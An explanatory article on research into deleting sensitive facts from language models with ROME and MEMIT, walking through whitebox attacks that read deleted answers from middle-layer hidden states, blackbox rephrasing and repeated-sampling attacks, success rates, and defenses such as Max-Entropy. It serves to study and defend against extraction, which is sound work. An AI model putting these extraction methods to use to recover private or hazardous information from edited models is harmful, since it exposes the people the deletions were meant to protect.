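# Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from Language Models? Patil, Hase and Bansal on Model Editing and Extraction Attacks

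## What it means to delete a fact from a model's weights

Large language models are neural networks trained on enormous collections of documents to predict text one piece at a time. During training they learn facts, including some their developers would rather they hadn't, such as a private person's home address or the steps for making a weapon. These facts are stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. No single entry in the weights holds the home address, so it can't be deleted like a row in a database. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge, or the influence of particular training data, from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Model editing is a narrower approach that adjusts a few weights to change the model's output for one fact and little else.

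Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal of UNC Chapel Hill used model editing to delete facts from language models and then tried to recover them, in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?* They posted the paper in September 2023, and the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted it as a spotlight for 2024. They wanted to find out how a developer can delete one specific piece of sensitive information from a model, and how anyone can test that it is gone. By sensitive information they mean a question and its answer that a model should not know or reveal. After they used a leading editing method to "delete" facts from GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, their attacks recovered up to 38% of those facts with 20 guesses per fact.

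### The case for changing weights

In 2023 the usual way to keep a model from revealing something was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training favors the answers they prefer, including refusals. Patil and colleagues object that clever prompts can still get past the refusals, and that the answer may still be in the model's weights. They find it troubling that a model could be able to describe how to make a bioweapon, even if it refuses to. Removing the material from the training data would keep the model from learning it in the first place, but finding every trace of it is hard, and checking that the removal worked means paying for a new training run.

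The second complaint is more serious when a model's weights are public. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, stop partway and inspect its internal state, and a refusal that appears only in the final output does not prevent this. If the fact were absent from the weights, neither a new prompt nor an internal probe could extract it. Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* for models that take images as well as text, and add that a little further training can undo refusals.

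Developers have good reason to want weights that don't contain the fact, but that is a reason to edit the model only if editing removes the fact from the weights.

### Tokens, layers and the store of keys and values

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One of the paper's own examples is the prompt "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in", which GPT-J should continue with "Spain". Each token gets a vector, a list of numbers, and this vector travels up through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. The vector as it stands after a given layer is the token's hidden state. Each layer adds to the hidden state without wiping it:

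h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l. The term a(l) comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) comes from the MLP, a small two-step network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where in this process a fact comes in. They added noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model lost the right answer. They then restored single hidden states to the values they had without the noise, to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect,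 and the MLP contributed far more there than attention did.

From this they modeled the MLP as a store of keys and values. The first step of the MLP turns the hidden state into a vector k, the key, which encodes the subject. The second step multiplies the key by a matrix W to produce the value Wk, which encodes the information the model retrieves about that subject. Changing a fact then means changing the value that W returns for one key.

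### ROME's update

Meng, Bau and colleagues built an editing method on this picture called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME gets the key by running the subject's name through the model after several random openings and averaging the vectors that reach W at the name's last token. It gets the new value by using gradient descent to search for the MLP output that best produces the desired answer. The search also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "[subject] is a", so that the model still treats the university as a university. Patil and colleagues kept this method but gave the search different goals, such as making the true answer improbable.

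With key and value in hand, no further training is necessary, because the change to W has a closed formula. In the notation of Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, it is

ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

- ΔW is the matrix that ROME adds to W.
- k is the key, a column of numbers, and kᵀ is the same numbers as a row.
- r is the residual, the new value minus the old one, Wk.
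- C sums up the keys already in use. It is the product KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a large sample of Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.

The denominator is a single number that scales ΔW so that ΔWk equals r, which means the edited matrix returns exactly the new value for k. For any other input x, the edit changes the output by r times kᵀC⁻¹x / kᵀC⁻¹k, a fraction that measures how much x overlaps with the key.

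A case with two dimensions makes this concrete. Let C be the identity matrix, so that it drops out, and let k = (3, 4) and r = (1, −2). The denominator is 3² + 4² = 25, and

ΔW = (1/25) × [3, 4; −6, −8] = [0.12, 0.16; −0.24, −0.32]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Applied to k, this gives 0.12×3 + 0.16×4 = 1 and −0.24×3 − 0.32×4 = −2, which is r. Applied to (4, −3), which is perpendicular to k, it gives (0, 0), so the store returns for that input whatever it returned before. But take (7, 1), the sum of those two vectors. It also gets the full (1, −2), because its overlap with k is as large as k's own. An edit to one subject therefore spills over onto inputs whose keys point partly the same way. C is there to limit the spill: where the existing keys crowd along some direction, C is large in that direction and C⁻¹ is small, so the update leans on less crowded ones.

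### How MEMIT differs

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed for changing thousands of facts at once, uses the same store and a related formula,

ΔW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where K now holds the keys of all the facts to be changed, side by side, and R holds their residuals. It also divides the work among several layers. In their GPT-J experiments Patil and colleagues applied ROME at layer 6 and MEMIT at layers 5 to 7. Layer 5 takes on a third of the required change, layer 6 half of what is then still missing, and layer 7 the rest.

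Patil and colleagues deleted one fact at a time, and for that case they describe the spreading as the only difference between the methods. Strictly, there is a second difference, which *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out. ROME imposes the new value as an exact constraint, while MEMIT uses a least-squares compromise between the new association and the old ones. With the toy numbers, MEMIT's formula at a single layer moves the value for k by only 25/26 of r, about (0.96, −1.92).

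### What the edit leaves in place

Both formulas change the value a key maps to, but neither has a term for the old answer, which may also be stored elsewhere in the network. The hidden state is a running sum, and an edit at layer 6 changes one MLP's contribution to it. Later layers receive a changed input, so what they add may change too, but neither formula requires them to stop adding "Spain". The tokens after the subject also have their own hidden states.

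Evidence for this worry predates the deletion paper. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows and found that many seem to sit outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Yet using ROME to edit layer 6 achieved, on average, 99% of the possible change in the target's probability. A fact's traced location barely helped predict how well an edit would work. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the traced location raised that to 94.8%. They hypothesize that an edit at one layer can "override" information that other layers carry. If they are right, editing can be very effective at changing a model's answer while leaving the original fact in its weights.

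The update can also reveal which subject was edited. Both rows of the toy matrix are multiples of the key, (3, 4). When C is the identity, anyone who subtracts the old weights from the new ones can read the key from the difference. In the general case, they must first multiply the difference by C. Sun and colleagues used this to build an attack that picks the edited subjects from a list of candidates, with recall above 99% on one Llama 3 model. The attacker needs the weights from both before and after the edit. Someone with the old weights could ask the old model for the deleted fact, but they would first need to know what to ask, and the edit reveals that.

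### When a fact counts as deleted

Patil and colleagues concede that "deleting" is underdefined for language models, though not for databases. The unlearning literature has a strict definition. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "unlearning" for procedures that produce a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified set of training data. They say editing overwrites behavior without removing the data's influence. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly distinguishes removal, which targets the influence of training data on a model's parameters, from suppression, which targets the model's outputs.

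The retraining standard fits poorly with what Patil and colleagues wanted. A home address may occur in many documents that nobody has listed, and the person who lives there cares whether the model reveals it, whichever document it came from. Patil and colleagues therefore borrowed from computer security and counted a fact as deleted if an attack failed to extract it. An attacker who wants the answer A to a question Q runs some procedure on the model to collect a set of candidate answers. The size of the set is the attack budget, B, and the attack succeeds if the set contains A.

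Earlier work had mostly counted an extraction only when the answer came out in one shot, with B = 1. In the fuller wording of their preprint, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, call that too strict a standard, and they give three situations in which a short list does the damage:

- **Password attempts.** The attacker does not know the answer but can check up to B guesses, as with logging in to someone's account.
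- **Parallel pursuit.** The attacker has no need to know which candidate is right, and can act on all of them. Someone bent on harassment can write to every email address on the list.
- **Verification by the data owner.** The "attacker" is the person concerned, or a regulator, who already knows the answer and wants assurance that it cannot be had within B candidates.

A phone number among ten candidates is, as they say, hardly a guarantee of privacy. The main experiments use B = 20.

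One weakness of the definition is that it ignores lucky guesses. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar measure, the expected score of the most revealing answer among k random samples from a model. In one example, the question is which bus route number replaced route 666 to Hel, in Poland. A comparison model, retrained without the material to be forgotten, produced gibberish as its most likely answer, but the correct number, 669, appeared among 64 samples, presumably as a lucky guess. A model is unlikely to guess a phone number this way, but it could guess a country or a city, and Patil, Hase and Bansal's tests use public facts with one-token answers. Some attacks that succeed at B = 20 may therefore recover answers that a model could infer without ever having learned the fact.

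The definition also assumes that the attacker knows the question. Sun and colleagues consider this a relatively strong assumption, since it means knowing the prompt that the developer edited. The assumption is fairly natural for the data owner or anyone seeking a particular person's address, but less so for an attacker searching for whatever a company has chosen to hide.

### Whitebox and blackbox access

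An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. Whitebox attackers have the weights and architecture, so they can run the model themselves and read its hidden states. Blackbox attackers can only send prompts and receive randomly sampled outputs. These correspond to the two common ways of releasing a model, publishing the weights or selling access through an interface. Patil and colleagues checked that OpenAI's interface, as of September 2023, allowed all the sampling their blackbox attack needs.

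Patil, Hase and Bansal argued that tests of deletion should include whitebox probes even when the outputs look clean. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) have since supported this mathematically in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, proving that leakage at the output can be zero while the hidden state contains an arbitrarily large amount of information. A model's last step multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score for each token, then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. So if some direction in the hidden state raises all scores equally, any amount of information can lie along that direction without affecting the output.

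The theorem shows that this condition is possible, but experiments are needed to find out whether real methods leave models in it. In one of their experiments, a Llama 2 model answered 2004 after an unlearning procedure, when the true answer was 2005. A small decoder that they trained on the hidden states of a late layer answered 2005. The procedure was further training of the whole network, not a ROME edit, but a test of the model's output alone would have passed it.

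### Measuring attack success and damage

Attack-Success@B is the share of deleted facts for which the attack works. For N facts, count those whose true answer is among the attacker's B candidates, and divide by N. A developer wants this low, which is easy to arrange by wrecking the model. Patil and colleagues therefore write the aim as a trade-off, in which M is the original model and M* the edited one:

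minimize Attack-Success@B(M*) + λ · Damage(M*, M)

λ sets how much lost knowledge is acceptable for a given reduction in risk. Patil, Hase and Bansal never fix its value, since a hospital and a game studio would choose differently. They report attack success and damage separately and don't use a formula to pick an overall winner. Whether a defense that leaks less but does more damage is better depends on the use.

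Patil, Hase and Bansal measure the damage from an edit as the change in accuracy on two sets of other facts. An answer counts as correct if the generated text contains the true answer. Random Δ-Acc uses 100 other facts, drawn at random from the same dataset after each edit. Neighborhood Δ-Acc uses facts with the same relation and the same true answer as the deleted one. If the deleted fact is that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain, its neighbors are other things that are in Spain. Neighborhood Δ-Acc is the harder test because the neighbors' keys may overlap with the edited key, like (7, 1) in the toy case, and because a method that just made the model stop saying "Spain" would fail it.

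The last metric is the Rewrite Score, which Hase and colleagues introduced to measure whether an edit took effect. It is the change in the target's probability as a fraction of the largest change possible. When the edit raises the probability of a new answer from p to p*, the score is (p* − p)/(1 − p). When it lowers the probability of the true answer, the score is 1 − p*/p, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.004 scores 0.99. The score depends only on the model's final output for the prompt used in the edit. An edit can therefore score close to 1 even if "Spain" is still among the most likely tokens a few layers earlier, or returns when someone words the question differently.

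## How the deleted facts were recovered

After an edit, a high Rewrite Score confirms only that GPT-J no longer continues "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in" with "Spain". Patil and colleagues also looked for the deleted answer in the hidden states of the middle layers and in the model's answers to other wordings of the question.

### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

None of the numbers in a hidden state is labeled "Spain", but the model's last step already turns such a state into probabilities for tokens. The logit lens is a technique that applies this step early, to the hidden state of a middle layer:

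D(l) = softmax(LayerNorm[h(l)] W_U)

LayerNorm rescales the hidden state h(l). The matrix W_U, which has one column per vocabulary token, then converts the result into scores, and softmax turns the scores into D(l), a distribution over next tokens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this is equivalent to having the later layers add nothing. It can work because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a middle state is often already close in form to the final one.

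A toy model, simplified by leaving out the rescaling, has two numbers in its hidden state and three tokens in its vocabulary. The columns of W_U are (1, 1) for "Spain", (1, 0) for "Madrid" and (−1, 1) for "the". If the state after some middle layer is (2, 1), the scores are 3, 2 and −1, and softmax gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If the final layer then adds (−3, −1), the state becomes (−1, 0), the scores become −1, −1 and 1, and the probabilities become 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. The model outputs "the", but anyone who computes the probabilities one layer earlier can still recover "Spain", at 0.72.

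Patil and colleagues show the same pattern with the university. In the early layers, the lens gives junk such as "Relation" and "Conjunction". In later layers, "Spain" enters the top four behind "Downtown", "Dublin" and "Switzerland", rises to second place behind "Madrid", and then drops to third. By the last layer, the top four are "the", "a", "Madrid" and "one", so the edit would pass a test of the output.

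The lens works better on some models than on others. Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favored some tokens over others until the very end of the network. They got better predictions by training a small correction for each layer, which translates the hidden state before the last step. An attack that uses the plain lens can therefore miss an answer that is present, so finding nothing is weak evidence of deletion.

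### Head Projection and Probability Delta

The **Head Projection** attack collects the k most probable tokens from each layer in a chosen set L:

C = ⋃ top-k(D(l)), over all l in L

C is the set of candidate answers, and the budget is B = k × |L|, where k is the number of tokens taken from each layer and |L| is the number of layers. To choose k and L, Patil and colleagues tried several ways of dividing 20 candidates among layers on a separate set of 100 facts. For GPT-J, the best was to take 4 tokens from each of layers 17 to 21. An attacker with the weights could tune the attack in the same way, by taking facts they already know and deleting them from their own copy of the model.

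ROME edits layer 6, and the layers that reveal "Spain" come more than ten layers later. The word therefore either survives the edit or reappears after it, as we would expect if later layers keep adding the old answer.

The **Probability Delta** attack uses the changes between neighboring layers. A deleted answer has to rise into the top of the distribution and later fall out of it, so it may be among the tokens whose probability moves most:

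C = ⋃ [top-k(D(l+1) − D(l)) ∪ bottom-k(D(l+1) − D(l))], over all l in L

In the toy model, "the" rises by 0.77 in the last step, "Madrid" falls by 0.16 and "Spain" falls by 0.61. With k = 1, the candidates are "the", which rises most, and "Spain", which falls most. On GPT-J, tuning selected a simpler version that ignores the falls and takes the 2 largest rises from each of 10 layers (8, 9 and 16 to 23). Using differences may help when the lens is biased toward certain tokens, because subtraction removes any bias that two neighboring layers share.

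Both attacks allow 20 candidates, but some may be duplicates because the same tokens recur from layer to layer. In the university example, "Madrid", "Spain" and "Catalonia" all appear more than once. An attacker looking for the country can also immediately rule out "the" and "Downtown", so the remaining list may be much shorter than 20.

### Asking the question differently

The **Input Rephrasing** attack needs only blackbox access. An attacker writes R paraphrases of the prompt, x₁ to x_R, and draws S random answers to each from the edited model M*:

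C = ⋃ {ŷ₁, …, ŷ_S drawn from P(y | x_r; M*)}, over r = 1, …, R

The budget is B = R × S, where R is the number of paraphrases and S is the number of samples for each. For GPT-J, 4 paraphrases with 5 samples each worked best. In the paper's example, the paraphrased prompt is "The Autonomous University of Madrid is located in the country of", and "Spain" appears among the answers.

Rephrased prompts can recover a deleted fact even though ROME's edits usually carry over to paraphrases, because the true answer only has to turn up in one sample. When Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert false answers into GPT-J, the false answer was more probable than the true one for 99.1% of rephrased prompts. Even so, if the true answer has a 2% chance of appearing in each sample, the chance that at least one of 20 independent samples contains it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%.

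To make their paraphrases, Patil and colleagues gave a paraphrasing model the whole sentence, including the answer, kept only the versions that still ended with the answer, and then cut the answer off. A data owner checking a deletion could do this, but a real attacker couldn't, because they wouldn't know the answer. The procedure may also put hints in the prompt. For example, "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in" could sensibly end with "Madrid", but adding "the country of" rules that out. An attacker could write a similar prompt by hand, but the experiment doesn't measure how well that would work.

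### How often the attacks worked

The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset of statements to complete, and zsRE, a dataset of short questions and answers derived from Wikipedia. Patil and colleagues kept facts with one-token answers that appeared in the text GPT-J generated from the prompt. This happened for 34% of the one-token CounterFact prompts and 25% of those from zsRE. They also required the answer to have a probability of at least 0.02 as the next token before the edit. Their final samples were 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE.

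Patil, Hase and Bansal first attacked edits made with Empty Response, an objective that raises the probability of a filler answer, here "dummy". The table gives the percentage of deleted facts that each attack recovered with B = 20. Neighbor damage is the Neighborhood Δ-Acc in percentage points, which they did not report for zsRE.

| Model, editing method and dataset | Head Projection | Probability Delta | Input Rephrasing | Rewrite Score | Neighbor damage |
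|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME, CounterFact | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 | 0.996 | 3.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, CounterFact | 67.1 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 0.875 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME, zsRE | 36.8 | 59.1 | 13.0 | 0.998 | – |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | 88.6 | 88.1 | 29.3 | 0.913 | – |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, CounterFact | 28.1 | 34.3 | 5.6 | 0.997 | 1.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT, CounterFact | 87.0 | 89.7 | 50.4 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
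| Llama-2-7B, ROME, CounterFact | 62.1 | 62.9 | 56.1 | 0.746 | 15.2 |

The paper's headline figure of 38% comes from the first row, where whitebox attacks recovered that share of the facts even though the edits were almost perfect by the usual measure. With a single guess, Probability Delta recovered 18%. Allowing more than 20 candidates barely improved any of the three attacks. The choice of filler also affected the results. With "I don't know" in place of "dummy", Head Projection succeeded 54.9% of the time.

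MEMIT did worse than ROME in nearly every comparison, and on zsRE Head Projection recovered 89% of the facts MEMIT was supposed to have deleted. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may leave more for an attacker to find, or that MEMIT's edits may be weaker. The GPT-J results fit the second explanation, since MEMIT's Rewrite Scores are lower there. But on GPT-2 XL its Rewrite Score was nearly perfect and Head Projection still succeeded 87% of the time, so a weak effect on the output can't be the whole reason.

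The Llama-2-7B figures are harder to interpret. In their preprint, Patil and colleagues say ROME was less effective on this model than on GPT-J, even after they adjusted its settings. A Rewrite Score of 0.746 means the edits achieved only about three quarters of the possible change, and they lowered accuracy on neighboring facts by 15 points. The attacks succeeded more often than on GPT-J, but partly because the edits were poorer, so these results are weak evidence that newer or larger models are harder to edit safely.

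### How much of this is guessing?

Patil and colleagues don't report how often 20 candidates would include the right answer by chance if the model had never learned the fact. Meng and colleagues, who compiled CounterFact, count an average of 60 different answers for each type of relation. If those answers were equally likely, 20 different guesses would include the right one a third of the time, which is close to the 37% success rate.

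The true rate for guessing could be lower, since the attacks waste candidates on repeats and on words like "the". It could also be higher, because some answers are more likely than others and the question often contains a clue. For example, a model that had never encountered the Autonomous University of Madrid could still work out the country from the name, and deleting the fact about the university isn't supposed to delete the fact that Madrid is in Spain. Choosing facts that GPT-J "knows" doesn't solve the problem, because a model can also pass that test by guessing well.

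Random guessing is unlikely to explain all of these results. One random guess among 60 answers would be right less than 2% of the time, while Probability Delta was right 18% of the time. The 67% and 73% rates for MEMIT on CounterFact are also about double what 20 random guesses among 60 would give. But neither comparison rules out that clues in the question helped.

A fairly easy control would be to score each candidate list against the wrong fact. For example, one could check whether the candidates for the Madrid university include the country of some other university in the dataset. If that happened nearly as often as the attack succeeded, the lists would mostly reflect which countries are common. This control would not catch clues in names, so it would also help to run the attacks on invented subjects with equally suggestive names. Without such controls, 38% is an upper limit on how often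 these two whitebox attacks found a trace of the deleted fact in the first setting. An attacker might succeed more often by also using the logit lens on rephrased prompts.

Whether a recovered fact was stored in the model or produced by chance matters more for some secrets than for others. Someone who wants a password doesn't care which. But a developer can't be expected to push an attack's success rate below what it would be against a model that had never seen the fact.

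### Leak@k and newer unlearning methods

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh and colleagues applied the idea of many attempts to newer methods, which unlearn by further training on the material to be forgotten. They did have a control: a model trained without that material. Their measure is

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

where S₁ to S_k are scores between 0 and 1 for how much each of k random answers reveals, and E is the expected value. Suppose that an answer scores 1 if it contains the secret and 0 if it doesn't. Then leak@k is the probability that at least one of k samples contains it, and its average over all questions is the Attack-Success@k one would expect from sampling the original prompt k times. It is the Input Rephrasing attack without the rephrasing, and it uses no hidden states. For a leak of 2% per sample it gives 33% at k = 20, as before, and 73% at k = 64.

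To estimate the chance that at least one of k answers leaks the deleted fact, Patil, Hase and Bansal draw n = 200 answers to each question. If c of them leak the fact, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. This is the share of all sets of k answers, chosen from the n, that include a leak. It is less noisy than drawing k answers once.

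One of their tests used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. The models had to forget 20 of the authors, and a separate language model judged whether each answer implied the true one. These are some of the results for a small Llama 3.2 model, with unrestricted sampling:

| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Trained without the 20 authors | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
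| GradDiff | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| RULE | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

GradDiff lowers the probability of the unwanted answers while training the model to keep the others. NPO penalizes the model for giving the unwanted answers more probability than it originally did, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods provide only an "illusion of forgetting" is too sweeping. A control model that had never seen the 20 authors "leaked" 45% of the answers within 16 samples, presumably because many questions about a novelist's genre or background are easy to guess. GradDiff and NPO leak more than the control, so they probably fail to remove some of the information. BLUR-NPO leaks less than the control at every number of samples they tried, so it makes little sense to attribute all of its 55% leakage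 to a failure to forget.

RULE, their own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model during training and adds any that leak to the list of things to forget. On TOFU it nearly eliminated the leak without lowering accuracy on the remaining authors. The improvement was much smaller on questions about BBC news articles, where RULE scored 0.68 at 128 samples and BLUR-NPO scored 0.79. The control model also produced some of those answers. Besides the number of the Polish bus route, it correctly gave the number of jobs Vodafone planned to cut (11,000) within 128 samples.

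Repeated sampling is still useful despite the problem with guessing. The usual test checks only the model's most likely answer. On TOFU, the NPO model passed that test for 81% of the questions, but when Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled answers to those same questions, 10.7% of the samples leaked. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) similarly argues that, for passages memorized from training data, testing only the most likely continuation can underestimate what users can extract with several tries.

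Sampling also gives some evidence about secrets that take several tokens, such as phone numbers and addresses, whereas the deletion experiments used only one-token answers. In one of the news examples, the secret was the £45.50 price of a driving test in Northern Ireland. The unlearned model gave the correct digit after the pound sign a probability of only 0.18, but by the end of the price the probability was about 0.86. Once an attacker gets the first part of a secret, the rest may be easy to extract. Patil and colleagues suggest in their preprint that the logit lens could also extract longer answers one token at a time, though they didn't test this.

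Leakage depends heavily on top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. With p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with more samples, even at a high temperature, which makes sampling more random. With p at 1, it grew even at a low temperature. A company that offers a model through an interface can limit top-p, but anyone who downloads the weights can set it as they like.

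## Which defenses worked and which failed

Patil and colleagues wanted defenses that work against an attacker who has the model's weights. They kept ROME and MEMIT as the editing methods and changed the goal of the edit.

### Six objectives for the same edit

ROME searches for a new value that maximizes or minimizes an objective, and a developer can replace that objective without changing the rest of the method. With any of the six objectives below, ROME changes only the matrix at layer 6 of GPT-J. The objectives differ in which probabilities that change is meant to shift.

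Three objectives come from earlier work and deal only with the model's final output after the prompt x:

- Empty Response maximizes p(d | x; M*), the probability that the edited model M* continues with a filler answer d, such as "dummy".
- Fact Erasure minimizes p(y | x; M*), where y is the true answer.
- Error Injection maximizes p(y* | x; M*), where y* is a false answer, such as another country. Patil and colleagues include it only for comparison, since nobody wants a model to give wrong answers to sensitive questions.

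The other three are new. The Head Projection defense takes its name from the attack it is meant to stop. It applies the logit lens during the search and penalizes the edit when the true answer ranks near the top in a middle layer. The search minimizes

(1/|L|) Σ max(0, D(l)_answer − D(l)_k + m), summed over the layers l in L

L is the set of defended layers, including the last. D(l)_answer is the probability the lens assigns to the true answer at layer l, D(l)_k is the probability of the k-th most likely token there, and m is a margin. A layer adds nothing to the loss once the answer is less probable than the k-th token by at least m. In the toy model, "Spain" had a probability of 0.72 and "Madrid", in second place, had 0.27. With k = 2 and m = 0.1, the loss for that layer is 0.72 − 0.27 + 0.1 = 0.55. The search can reduce it by making the answer less likely or other tokens more likely.

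The Max-Entropy defense flattens the whole distribution at each defended layer. It maximizes

−(1/|L|) Σ_l Σ_y D(l)_y log D(l)_y

where y now runs over every token in the vocabulary. This quantity, the average entropy, is highest when all tokens are equally likely. The toy distribution of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.64, and an even split among three tokens has 1.10. If the distributions are nearly flat, the top of the list is close to arbitrary, and no token can rise or fall much between layers. The formula also doesn't contain the true answer, so a developer could use it without knowing what the secret is.

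The Input Rephrasing defense applies Fact Erasure to the original prompt and five paraphrases of it at the same time. It has no terms for the middle layers.

### Results on GPT-J

The table shows Patil and colleagues' results from using each objective with ROME to delete CounterFact facts from GPT-J. The attack columns give the percentage of facts recovered with 20 candidates. Neighbor damage is in percentage points.

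| Objective | Head Projection attack | Probability Delta attack | Input Rephrasing attack | Neighbor damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Response | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 | 3.8 |
| Fact Erasure | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 8.7 |
| Error Injection | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 | 9.6 |
| Head Projection defense | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 6.4 |
| Max-Entropy defense | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 | 6.3 |
| Input Rephrasing defense | 56.4 | 60.7 | 29.3 | 6.2 |

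Max-Entropy gave by far the best protection against the whitebox attacks. Patil and colleagues report that it cut attack success from 38% to 2.4% "without further damaging model knowledge", but this mixes two baselines. The 38% is for Empty Response, which damaged neighboring facts less than Max-Entropy did. Compared with Fact Erasure, the stronger baseline, Max-Entropy cut attack success from 25.4% to 2.4% and reduced the damage from 8.7 points to 6.3.

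Neither whitebox defense helped against rephrased prompts. The Input Rephrasing attack still recovered 27.9% of the facts after Max-Entropy, slightly more than after Fact Erasure. Max-Entropy flattens the distributions for one particular prompt, and a different wording produces different hidden states.

Patil and colleagues also tried constrained finetuning, which trains the same matrix by gradient descent and limits how far each weight can move. With Max-Entropy as the objective, the Rewrite Score and the damage were both zero, so the finetuning had no measurable effect. The three attacks then recovered 99.3%, 96.9% and 75.8% of the facts, which should be close to the rates for the unedited model.

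By that measure, Error Injection with ROME hid almost nothing from the whitebox attacks, although its Rewrite Score was 0.993. It was the best of the six defenses against rephrased prompts, presumably because the false answer took up most of the samples. A test of the outputs alone would have ranked it first. Patil and colleagues don't explain the 99% leakage. Perhaps inserting a false country keeps the model retrieving countries in its middle layers, including the true one. But that wouldn't explain why the Head Projection attack recovered only 20.7% of the facts after the same kind of edit on zsRE.

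### Why training on paraphrases failed

The Input Rephrasing defense stopped the Input Rephrasing attack when the attack used exactly the five paraphrases from the edit, but it failed whenever the attacker's wording differed at all. The edit had suppressed the answer only for the original prompt and those five paraphrases.

The extra prompts may also have weakened the edit for each one, because a single new value had to lower the answer's probability after six prompts at once. On zsRE, the Rewrite Score fell from 0.948 with Fact Erasure alone to 0.806 with the paraphrases added, and the Head Projection attack's success rate rose from 41% to 85%.

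More aggressive edits reduced the attack's success, but they also lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on random facts and 27.8 points on neighboring ones. Deleting the location of one university in Spain this way, for example, would also damage many of the model's answers about other things in Spain.

The paraphrases may not have caused this damage. With constrained finetuning, adding paraphrases to Fact Erasure cut the share of facts recovered by the Input Rephrasing attack from 29.1% to 13.1%. Neighbor damage was 27 points with or without them, so in that case it came from the editing method.

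Paraphrases helped again in UnLOK-VQA, a benchmark of 500 images, each with a question and an answer, that Patil and colleagues built for models that take images as well as text. They edited LLaVA-v1.5-7B with LoRA, which trains a small addition to a weight matrix. When an attack changed both the question and the image, training on paraphrases reduced its success rate from 45.5% to 32.2%, with little extra damage. The training paraphrases only put a neutral opening before the question, whereas the attack used newly generated images and prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Some of the protection therefore carried over to unfamiliar inputs.

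One difference between the methods might explain this. In these experiments, LoRA and ROME both add a column of numbers times a row to the weights, and the row determines which inputs the edit affects. ROME calculates the row in advance from the subject's key, but LoRA learns it along with the column, so training on paraphrases can change which inputs the edit affects. Nobody has tested this explanation in these experiments, and the models and data also differ.

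Formula-based edits can also make better use of paraphrases. In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) tried to remove everything a model knows about a person or other entity. They collected facts about the entity, paraphrased them, and searched for a change to the hidden state for each resulting prompt. A penalty kept the changed states close to each other, because changes that point in different directions can partly cancel out. They then wrote the changes into several layers with a formula like MEMIT's.

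On an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the score for adversarial questions about the entity fell from 77.7 to 31.4 with MEMIT and to 22.0 with this method. The score for related knowledge that the model should have kept fell from 90.7 to 76.4 with MEMIT and to 72.2 with this method. The method worked less well when a question referred to the entity without naming it. Better coverage of paraphrases still damaged some neighboring knowledge, though far less than the aggressive edits to GPT-J did.

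### Was the second whitebox attack really unforeseen?

Patil and colleagues designed their two whitebox defenses against the Head Projection attack and treated Probability Delta as an "unforeseen" attack. If it really were unforeseen, the 2.4% for Max-Entropy would be very encouraging, since a developer can't predict what attackers will try.

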